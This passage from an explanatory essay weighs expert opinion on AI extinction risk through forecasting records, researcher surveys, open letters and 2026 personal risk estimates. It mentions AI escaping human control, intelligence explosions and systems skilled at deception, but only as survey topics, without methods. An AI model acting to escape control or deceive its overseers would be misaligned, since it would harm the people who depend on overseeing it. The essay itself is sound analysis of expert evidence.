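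The reply weakens the comparison with religion but doesn't remove the problem. If a hundred people work on AI safety because an argument convinced them, we can't tell from their agreement how many others heard it, were unconvinced, and did something else. People who think neural networks are a dead end also seldom spend their lives training them, so some of the deep learning field's confidence in its methods comes from doubters leaving or never joining.

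### Whether building networks teaches anyone to predict them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could escape human control, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum post, discusses how much any of them should influence the rest of us on this question.

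They made one impressive prediction. When they started out, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. The three of them backed neural networks instead, and kept working on them through the lean years from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. But the post's author thinks they may have been right for the wrong reason. They liked networks because networks resemble the brain, yet backpropagation, the calculus procedure used to work out how to adjust each weight in training, has little in common with how brains learn. A commenter objected that they imitated the brain because of what brains can do, and got machines that can do a great deal, so their reasoning can't have been so far off.

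The author also points out that the pioneers, like almost everybody, failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. The post recommends giving their views more weight than most other sources, but less than physicists' views on the power of an atomic bomb, because nobody has that much expertise on AI's future. It applies the same standard to both sides, discounting Judea Pearl, who worries about the risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't, because they come from other branches of AI whose methods had achieved much less than neural networks.

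Technical knowledge did affect at least one of the three opinions. The author recalls an interview in which Hinton said he grew worried while working on a brain-like alternative to backpropagation, when he realized that backpropagation was going to be better. Someone who builds networks is well placed to notice this. But it concerns how capable the machines could become, and judging whether people could control them requires further evidence. Builders find out within weeks whether a training run has worked and can learn from thousands of such results, but they have had no comparable practice at predicting what AI will do to the world.

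### How past forecasts turned out

Muehlhauser wanted teams of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests, to work on long-term questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute did something close to this in 2022, when it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons for a tournament on threats to humanity. By the time the institute published its first scores, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

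| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

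Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The results probably favor the domain experts' forecasts by something closer to the ratio between the columns in any one row, which is between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios from all four rows would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the outcomes to be independent. They are far from independent, because all four are explained by AI improving faster than people expected.

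The specialists' optimism made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it.

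The better forecasters in the tournament were neither more nor less worried about extinction. The correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither skeptics nor people who fear extinction can cite a good forecasting record as evidence for their view.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's forecasts of AI abilities have also tended to be too low. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by 2030. It had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the panel began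 forecasting the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts, with a median date of 2028 for eight-hour tasks, compared with the experts' 2030.

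The latest scoring comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% in September. He is a party to the dispute, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he counted his own misses and found that most were too cautious.

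AI researchers made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The experts on the institute's panel had done better in 2025, when their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2040. Researchers' forecasts are also unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues add that the question's wording alone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

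People who worry about extinction now have a small forecasting record too. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly those who read its newsletter or follow its posts. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on one programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's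 most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Overall, they predicted AI's near future fairly well and the public's reaction less well. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

AI systems might eventually become a class of experts themselves. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far this skill carries over to less conventional questions, and the chance of human extinction is a very unconventional question.

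All these records concern what AI can do, how much it sells and what people think of it, usually within a few years. They are evidence against the claim that experts always exaggerate AI progress. They don't help as much with extinction, because there are no past forecasts to check, a problem Sarma and colleagues point out for AGI forecasting in general. When Muehlhauser could find no clearly trustworthy expert group, he would stop trying to classify his view as contrarian or not and remain quite uncertain about it. Having nobody to defer to doesn't entitle a person to more certainty, whether they think the danger is imaginary or doom is inevitable.

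### Skeptics inside the field

LeCun is himself an expert, so telling him to defer to experts does not answer his skepticism. He helped found deep learning and led AI research at Facebook from 2013, yet he thinks that large language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence and that fears that AI will cause human extinction are misplaced.

A person with LeCun's credentials can still hold a view that contradicts a whole field. Peter Duesberg was an eminent virologist when he denied that HIV causes AIDS, but that did not reduce the number of findings that had to be false for him to be right. LeCun's doubts about language models require far fewer findings to be false. He accepts that neural networks work and has spent years designing another kind of network to do what he thinks language models can't. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and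 perhaps much longer. Sarma and colleagues place him among the "paradigm shift advocates", who expect the path to AGI to run through deep learning but to need new ideas as well as scale. They treat this as one of the main positions in the debate. On extinction, he disagrees with a forecast that no experiment has established, so he has no body of results to overturn. His disagreement becomes more sweeping if he says the chance is practically zero, because then every colleague who takes the danger seriously must be badly wrong.

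Lewis's rule applies even to an expert, unless he is the world's sole authority, because his peers are his fellow experts. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio should therefore make all three less sure of their views.

An outsider who quotes only LeCun has picked one of three experts and needs a reason for the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally able judges put the chance of extinction at 20% and a third puts it at 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 13%. Multiplying the three numbers and taking the cube root, which gives more influence to a very low estimate, yields about 1.6%. The two methods give very different answers, but both are more than a hundred times the skeptic's estimate, so a distinguished dissenter should reduce the outsider's concern without eliminating it.

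Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender come from outside this circle. Bender and her colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce fluent language without understanding it. Whether a language model understands anything is partly a question about language and minds, so linguists and cognitive scientists have as good a claim to be heard on it as engineers. But what a larger model will be able to do is a question about networks, and there Marcus and Bender are more like the astronomers, who knew what a spacecraft needed but not what engineers could build. None of the contests above scored linguists or cognitive scientists as a separate group, so we don't know how well they would have done. Marcus also has allies among practitioners. Sarma and colleagues put him in the same camp as LeCun, at its more skeptical end.

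There are so many groups of experts that people can easily choose one that agrees with them. In 2014, people worried about AI could say that AI researchers had not thought about the long run, and some of the same people now cite Hinton as an authority. Skeptics who relied on AI researchers' lack of concern in 2014 can now cite linguists instead. A fairer procedure is to say which group's opinion would count, and why, before finding out what that opinion is.

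### The charge that practitioners dismiss outsiders

*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives a reason to distrust practitioners in particular. It traces their overconfidence partly to past criticism that proved mistaken. Researchers had most of the core ideas of deep learning by 1986, but other methods overshadowed theirs for decades, and critics repeatedly told them what neural networks could not do. So when outsiders say that no AI system can reliably predict crime or job performance, Kapoor and Narayanan argue, practitioners take them for more uninformed critics who will soon have to admit they were wrong.

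They add that the field treats every problem as a matter of collecting enough examples, and so regards nurses or social workers as people who label data. Announcing that AI will make a profession obsolete, they say, is like the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers and journalists. They grant that networks are more general than earlier methods and that skeptics have often been wrong, but they object to extrapolating from this history. They later softened one example, explaining that researchers don't believe networks can predict people's lives accurately, but are surprised by how badly the networks do it and by how hard it is to beat simple statistical formulas.

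The best reply to the charge of overconfidence is that the surveyed researchers predicted far too little, whereas an overconfident profession should have predicted too much. The charge better fits some prominent individuals, including those who promised self-driving cars within a few years. Outside experts did not reliably do better. Epoch AI cites a study in which biology experts, like superforecasters, drastically underestimated how much AI would help people without biological training. An old grudge may explain why practitioners ignore an objection, but it doesn't make the objection good. Lewis asks anyone who debunks an expert class, "How are you better?", and professionals whose livelihoods are at stake have motives too.

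But the charge still has force where success depends on more than the network. Nurses know parts of their work that outsiders never see, and AI has so far had less effect on work than its test scores might suggest. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that, as most forecasters expected, it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Nurses are therefore good experts for a skeptic to cite on whether AI will replace them within five years.

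Domain experts are less reliable on what a network can learn. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that domain knowledge mattered little in chess and Go, and in "highly circumscribed" tasks within language processing. A commenter who had co-written a critique of AI tests took them to mean language processing as a whole, and objected that domain knowledge seems unimportant there only to people who lack it. The commenter was right that the subject is large and ill-defined. But later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neural networks went on to have their greatest success with language.

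## What AI researchers say in surveys and public statements

Skeptics and people who fear AI both like to say that most experts agree with them. Several teams have sent questionnaires to thousands of AI researchers, but the answers depend heavily on who replied and how the questions were worded.

### Whether scaling will lead to AGI

The result that helps skeptics most comes from a poll for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Of the 475 members polled, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) adds that 77% of the respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

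Most of these members shared LeCun's doubt that larger language models will be enough, but they were judging only one route to AGI. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked a much larger group whether AGI is inevitable. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. If the two polls had reached the same people, at least 27% would have both doubted scaling and considered AGI inevitable, because 76% and 51% add up to 127%. A skeptic can therefore cite the AAAI poll for the claim that the field needs new ideas, but not for the claim that neural networks can never reach AGI.

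The terms are also vague. The UCL team deliberately left AGI undefined, and "current AI approaches" could mean larger versions of 2024's models or anything made of neural networks. A researcher who counts each new training method as a new approach could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within a few years.

The AAAI members answered before the results of 2026, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. Some of the 76% have presumably changed their minds since. Others may reasonably have kept their view, since a system can solve a famous mathematical problem and still be unable to do the full range of intellectual work.

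Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Some people expect such systems to set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. The interviewees accepted that AI might improve itself but disagreed about when. Researchers at the leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than those at universities did.

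The company researchers may know more because they use systems the public hasn't seen, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it. Twenty-five interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and the participants weren't a random sample. The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found through papers and workshops on related subjects or through recommendations from earlier participants and colleagues, so they mostly reached people interested in the idea.

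### The chance of extinction in the 2023 survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The figures people usually quote come from the October 2023 survey.

For that round her team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading conferences and journals. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and the team paid participants. AI Impacts found that 18,459 of the 20,066 addresses worked, and 2,778 of the people at those addresses answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

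Sandkühler and colleagues report results from a survey in which nearly every respondent answered two questions about an outcome as bad as extinction. One was the same for everyone and was about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other was more direct, and each person got one of three versions chosen at random.

| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
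|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines better than people at every task will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

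*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that answers to the question about future AI advances with no time limit had a median of 5% and a mean (the ordinary average) of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and a few high answers can pull the mean well above it. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Both figures are correct, but quoting only the median makes the profession look calmer than quoting only the mean.

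The researchers' answers were also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked about losing control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Changing a few words doubled the median, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not a meaningful finding.

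The rest of the answers were largely optimistic, and a risk skeptic would agree with them. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of the respondents, and the median probability given to an extremely good outcome was 10%, twice the median for an extremely bad one. A majority, 55%, thought people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

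But nearly half of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. The survey also described computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Among respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, although most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

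The typical respondent in 2023 expected AI to turn out well and thought the public misunderstood it, but still put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at about 5%. That person would disagree both with people who call the risk imaginary and with people who call such an outcome likely.

### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace's team had written many of the questions from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that machines will become better than people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and he wanted funding for research on each danger instead.

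His objection to the assumption is weaker than it seems. The assumption appears only in the question that everyone received, not in the three direct questions about extinction. If it had inflated the answers, the question containing it should have produced the highest ones, but the mean answer to that question was 9%, against 16.2% for the direct question with no time limit. Grace adds that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

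She largely concedes the point about careful analysis. She calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. But people had often said that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and it doesn't matter for testing that claim whether the worried researchers had done the analysis. Anyone who uses the 5% to measure the danger, though, has no good reply to Dietterich.

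Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace acknowledges that the direct questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, so her team can't tell how much of the 5% belongs to each. She thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters and researchers often seem more concerned about those. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of AI researchers see a 5% chance of everyone dying.

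A more general worry is that 85% of the people the team wrote to did not answer. About 1,030 people gave at least 10% on the question that everyone received. Among all 18,459 people the invitation reached, the share who would have given at least 10% could be anywhere from 6%, if every nonrespondent would have answered zero, to 91%, if every nonrespondent would have given at least 10%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about who didn't answer and why.

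AI Impacts has some evidence on whether the people who answered its survey were representative of the field. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety specialists cannot have made up much of the sample. The median risk estimate was 5% both overall and among people who had thought little or very little about the subject. Women replied at about two-thirds of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher risk estimates.

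The 5% among people who had thought little about the subject answers the suspicion that worried people flocked to the survey. It doesn't deal with the opposite possibility, that people like Dietterich stayed away because they thought the subject foolish. A rough calculation shows how many of them it would take to matter. On the question that everyone received, 58% gave at least a 5% chance. Suppose that a share r of the whole field refused for this reason and would all have answered below 5%, and that everybody else who was silent resembles the people who replied. The median stays at 5% or more as long as

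0.58 × (1 − r) ≥ 0.5

which holds until r reaches about 0.14. That is roughly one in six of the people who did not reply. In 2024 the team invited people who declined to give a reason. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. Two in twelve happens to be one in six, but twelve replies out of tens of thousands are far too few to estimate anything. The true median could be a little under 5%. A median of 3% or 4% would still contradict people who think the danger is imaginary.

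Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation. She pointed out that the team had left out the conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that busy senior people would reply less often than junior ones. However, senior and junior respondents gave similar answers, so a lower response rate among senior people would not have changed the result much.

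### Answers in percentages and answers in odds

The format in which people give a probability can affect their answers far more than the choice of words. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a result the institute published in 2023. When people stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they stated it as "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

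A skeptic can reasonably suspect that some researchers who wrote 5% meant "very unlikely, but I won't say never". Grace replies that people who mean a tiny number but feel they must enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or more, and they can't all have meant practically zero. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the experiment, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who haven't.

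The experiment is a good reason to put little weight on anybody's exact figure, but it does not show that the tiny answer is what people really believe. The examples of rare events may have pushed answers down just as the percentage scale pushed them up. A chance of one in 15 million would have to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else until 2100, which is hard to defend.

Agree-or-disagree questions give yet another impression. Sandkühler and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of researchers who study language processing, in which 327 of a target group of 6,323 took part. In it, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who gives such an event a 5% chance might well disagree that it is plausible. The survey took place before ChatGPT became popular.

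### When researchers name their own worries

The UCL team thought that asking researchers for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024, it emailed 99,516 people who had published papers on AI since 2020. The analysis covers 4,260 people, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers. The team asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand.

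Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the danger that AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, came to 3.4%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answered, "Our survey suggests not".

The answers don't fully support that conclusion. The team asked for only one worry, so a person who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5% likely could name misinformation and still worry about extinction. No single worry got much more than a tenth of the answers. About 11% named malicious use, but that doesn't mean the other 89% are untroubled by it. In the 2023 survey, where researchers rated a list of dangers, 73% had substantial or extreme concern that AI could let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.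 People choose far more worries from a list than they name unprompted, and this is true of extinction too.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want, 2.0% named advanced AI, 1.6% named unspecified fears about safety, and 1.0% named the disempowerment of humanity. With the 3.4%, these add up to 12%, but the true share may be somewhat lower because one answer could be counted in up to three categories. Karanam herself says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control.

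Still, the survey is evidence about researchers' priorities. Few AI researchers were very worried about extinction in 2024, though a newspaper reader could easily have thought otherwise. In the survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks greater. Among those who disagreed that AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry and 1% named extinction or control. Among those who agreed, the figures were 2% and 5%. Doubts about AI's abilities and about its danger seem to go together among researchers.

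The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the people in the final analysis. The comparable figure for AI Impacts is 14% or 15%. The UCL team offered no payment and did little to find out how nonrespondents differ, though it warns that those who answered may not be typical. Its sample is larger than that of the 2023 survey, but its response rate is lower, and a larger sample does not correct for nonresponse bias.

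The UCL team also describes a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, which had a response rate of 8% and no forecasting questions. Bao and colleagues grouped respondents by how they rated risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, while 21% were simply positive and about 10% were skeptical. These results fit the 2023 survey better than the alarming headlines about it or the reassuring ones about the UCL survey do.

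### Panels and audiences that selected themselves

Other groups give very different probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to opinions about extinction, so the superforecasters' low figure remains the best survey evidence that a well-informed person can put the risk far below 5%.

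In a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median answer was 25%. These people have thought about the question more than almost anyone, but they also chose their careers because the danger seemed large to them. The figure reflects the views of the AI safety movement's leaders, not those of AI researchers as a whole.

Kestin and Soares show how much selection can affect survey results. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The audience answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers had, but was asked to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who filled in questionnaires both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median,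 to between 60% and 80%. Kestin and Soares themselves point out that people who go to a lecture with such a title are not a representative sample.

A survey can also produce a high risk estimate by setting a low threshold for harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 dangers over the next five years, assuming nobody took new precautions. The experts gave 18 of the dangers more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, with the highest estimate, 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or cyberattacks. Assuming practical precautions were in place, they still put five dangers above 10%.

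These numbers are several times as high as those in the 2023 survey and cover a much shorter period. But a catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in eight thousand of the world's population, and $100 billion is less than a third of what four large technology companies invest in AI infrastructure in a year. An expert could consistently give such an event a 20% probability and extinction 0.01%. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that AI is harmless, but not against the narrower claim that it could not end humanity. Saeri and colleagues add that the figures summarize the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies.

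The 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worked more closely with AI systems, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worries they raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. The interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction, so these answers cannot be compared with the 5%.

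### Whether to slow down

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Of the respondents, 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Slightly more people preferred faster progress than slower progress.

Three years later the balance may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most powerful ("frontier") AI systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

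The 2023 figure of 35% and the 2026 figure of more than half are only loosely comparable, so the rise may not reflect a large shift of opinion, though a shift would be no surprise after the events of 2026. In 2023 people chose a speed for all AI progress, on a scale that ran as far toward "much faster" as toward "much slower". The 2026 figure concerns only frontier development, which many researchers don't work on, and includes people who want to stop it altogether. People can also favor slowing down because they fear for jobs or elections, so even a firm majority for it would not mean that most researchers think AI may cause extinction.

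### What a signature commits a person to

Much of the public argument about expert opinion has relied on open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signing the letter meant endorsing that policy, and Gary Marcus signed it without being much concerned about extinction. Anyone who counts the signatures as expressions of concern about extinction therefore misclassifies him.

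Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it committed them to the view that the risk is large enough to deserve serious effort, but not to a position on how large it is, when it might come or what anyone should do.

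A person who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone can still consistently sign that sentence. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, more than most estimates of the death toll of the Second World War. But signing is hardly consistent with thinking that the whole idea is science fiction.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did politicians, religious leaders and celebrities. Signing requires no opinion about whether superintelligence is near. Someone could sign out of fear that it will arrive next year, or while believing that neural networks will never get there. Signers might also have reasons unrelated to extinction,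 such as the loss of jobs or freedoms.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. They are harder to dismiss as outsiders than the celebrities, because they are closer to the technology and many have money at stake in its success. But the statement is about the speed of development, so signing it doesn't show how likely a person thinks any particular outcome is. Not all employees of AI companies are researchers, either.

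Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than a hundred experts and the backing of some thirty governments. It reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, from biased decisions to the loss of human control, and recommends no policy. A scientist who contributes to such a review vouches that it describes the evidence fairly. The report makes the loss of control a subject that governments and scientists discuss seriously, but contributing to it does not commit anyone to thinking that humans are likely to lose control.

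Some statements claim a consensus. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, published in November 2026, attacked one company for trying to build AI that can build itself. Its summary begins "Experts agree", though the signers cannot speak for colleagues who did not sign. Many experts do agree that rushing to build such AI would be dangerous, but the researchers interviewed in 2025 disagreed on basic questions about how soon AI would improve itself and how to govern it. When AI Impacts described the argument for an intelligence explosion in 2023, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

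The number of signatures on a letter is weak evidence of how many people hold a view, because it depends on the share of the field that agrees and the share of those people who sign, and both are unknown. Suppose a field has 20,000 members and a letter gets 1,000 signatures. That could mean that 5% of the field agrees and all of them signed, or that 60% agrees and one in twelve of them signed. People who agree with a letter may not sign because they never see it, dislike one sentence, fear for their jobs or think letters are useless.

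Skeptics have gathered signatures too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter with more than 1,300 signatures calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. That is slightly more than *Pacing the Frontier* has and far fewer than the tens of thousands on the pause letter, but these counts don't show what most researchers think. The BCS signatures make being unworried a respectable position, as Hinton and Bengio do for worry.

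A modest number of well-qualified signers is enough to show that a view is respectable, meaning that well-informed people can hold it without being ignorant or foolish. One Turing Award winner's signature on the extinction statement refutes the old claim that no legitimate AI expert is worried. Showing that most researchers agree with him would require a poll of a properly chosen sample, and poll results are less dramatic than the letters.

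### The personal estimates of September 2026

In September 2026, employees of AI companies began to publicly state their own probabilities of AI catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that his post had 24 million views within two days and collected warnings from nine AI experts. Common Dreams reported that several researchers at leading AI companies had endorsed what he said.

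Coxon's post reports what other people think in private, and Coxon had just left them in protest. Statements colleagues made in their own names are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human judgments, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

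Later that month, a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the time for action might run out once AI begins to improve itself, and that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

Stating a probability commits a person to more than signing a letter does, because others can compare the number with their own and ask for the reasons. But each number is one person's opinion, and these people work mainly on AI safety or came forward because they were alarmed. Colleagues who would have said 1% had little reason to post their estimates that week.

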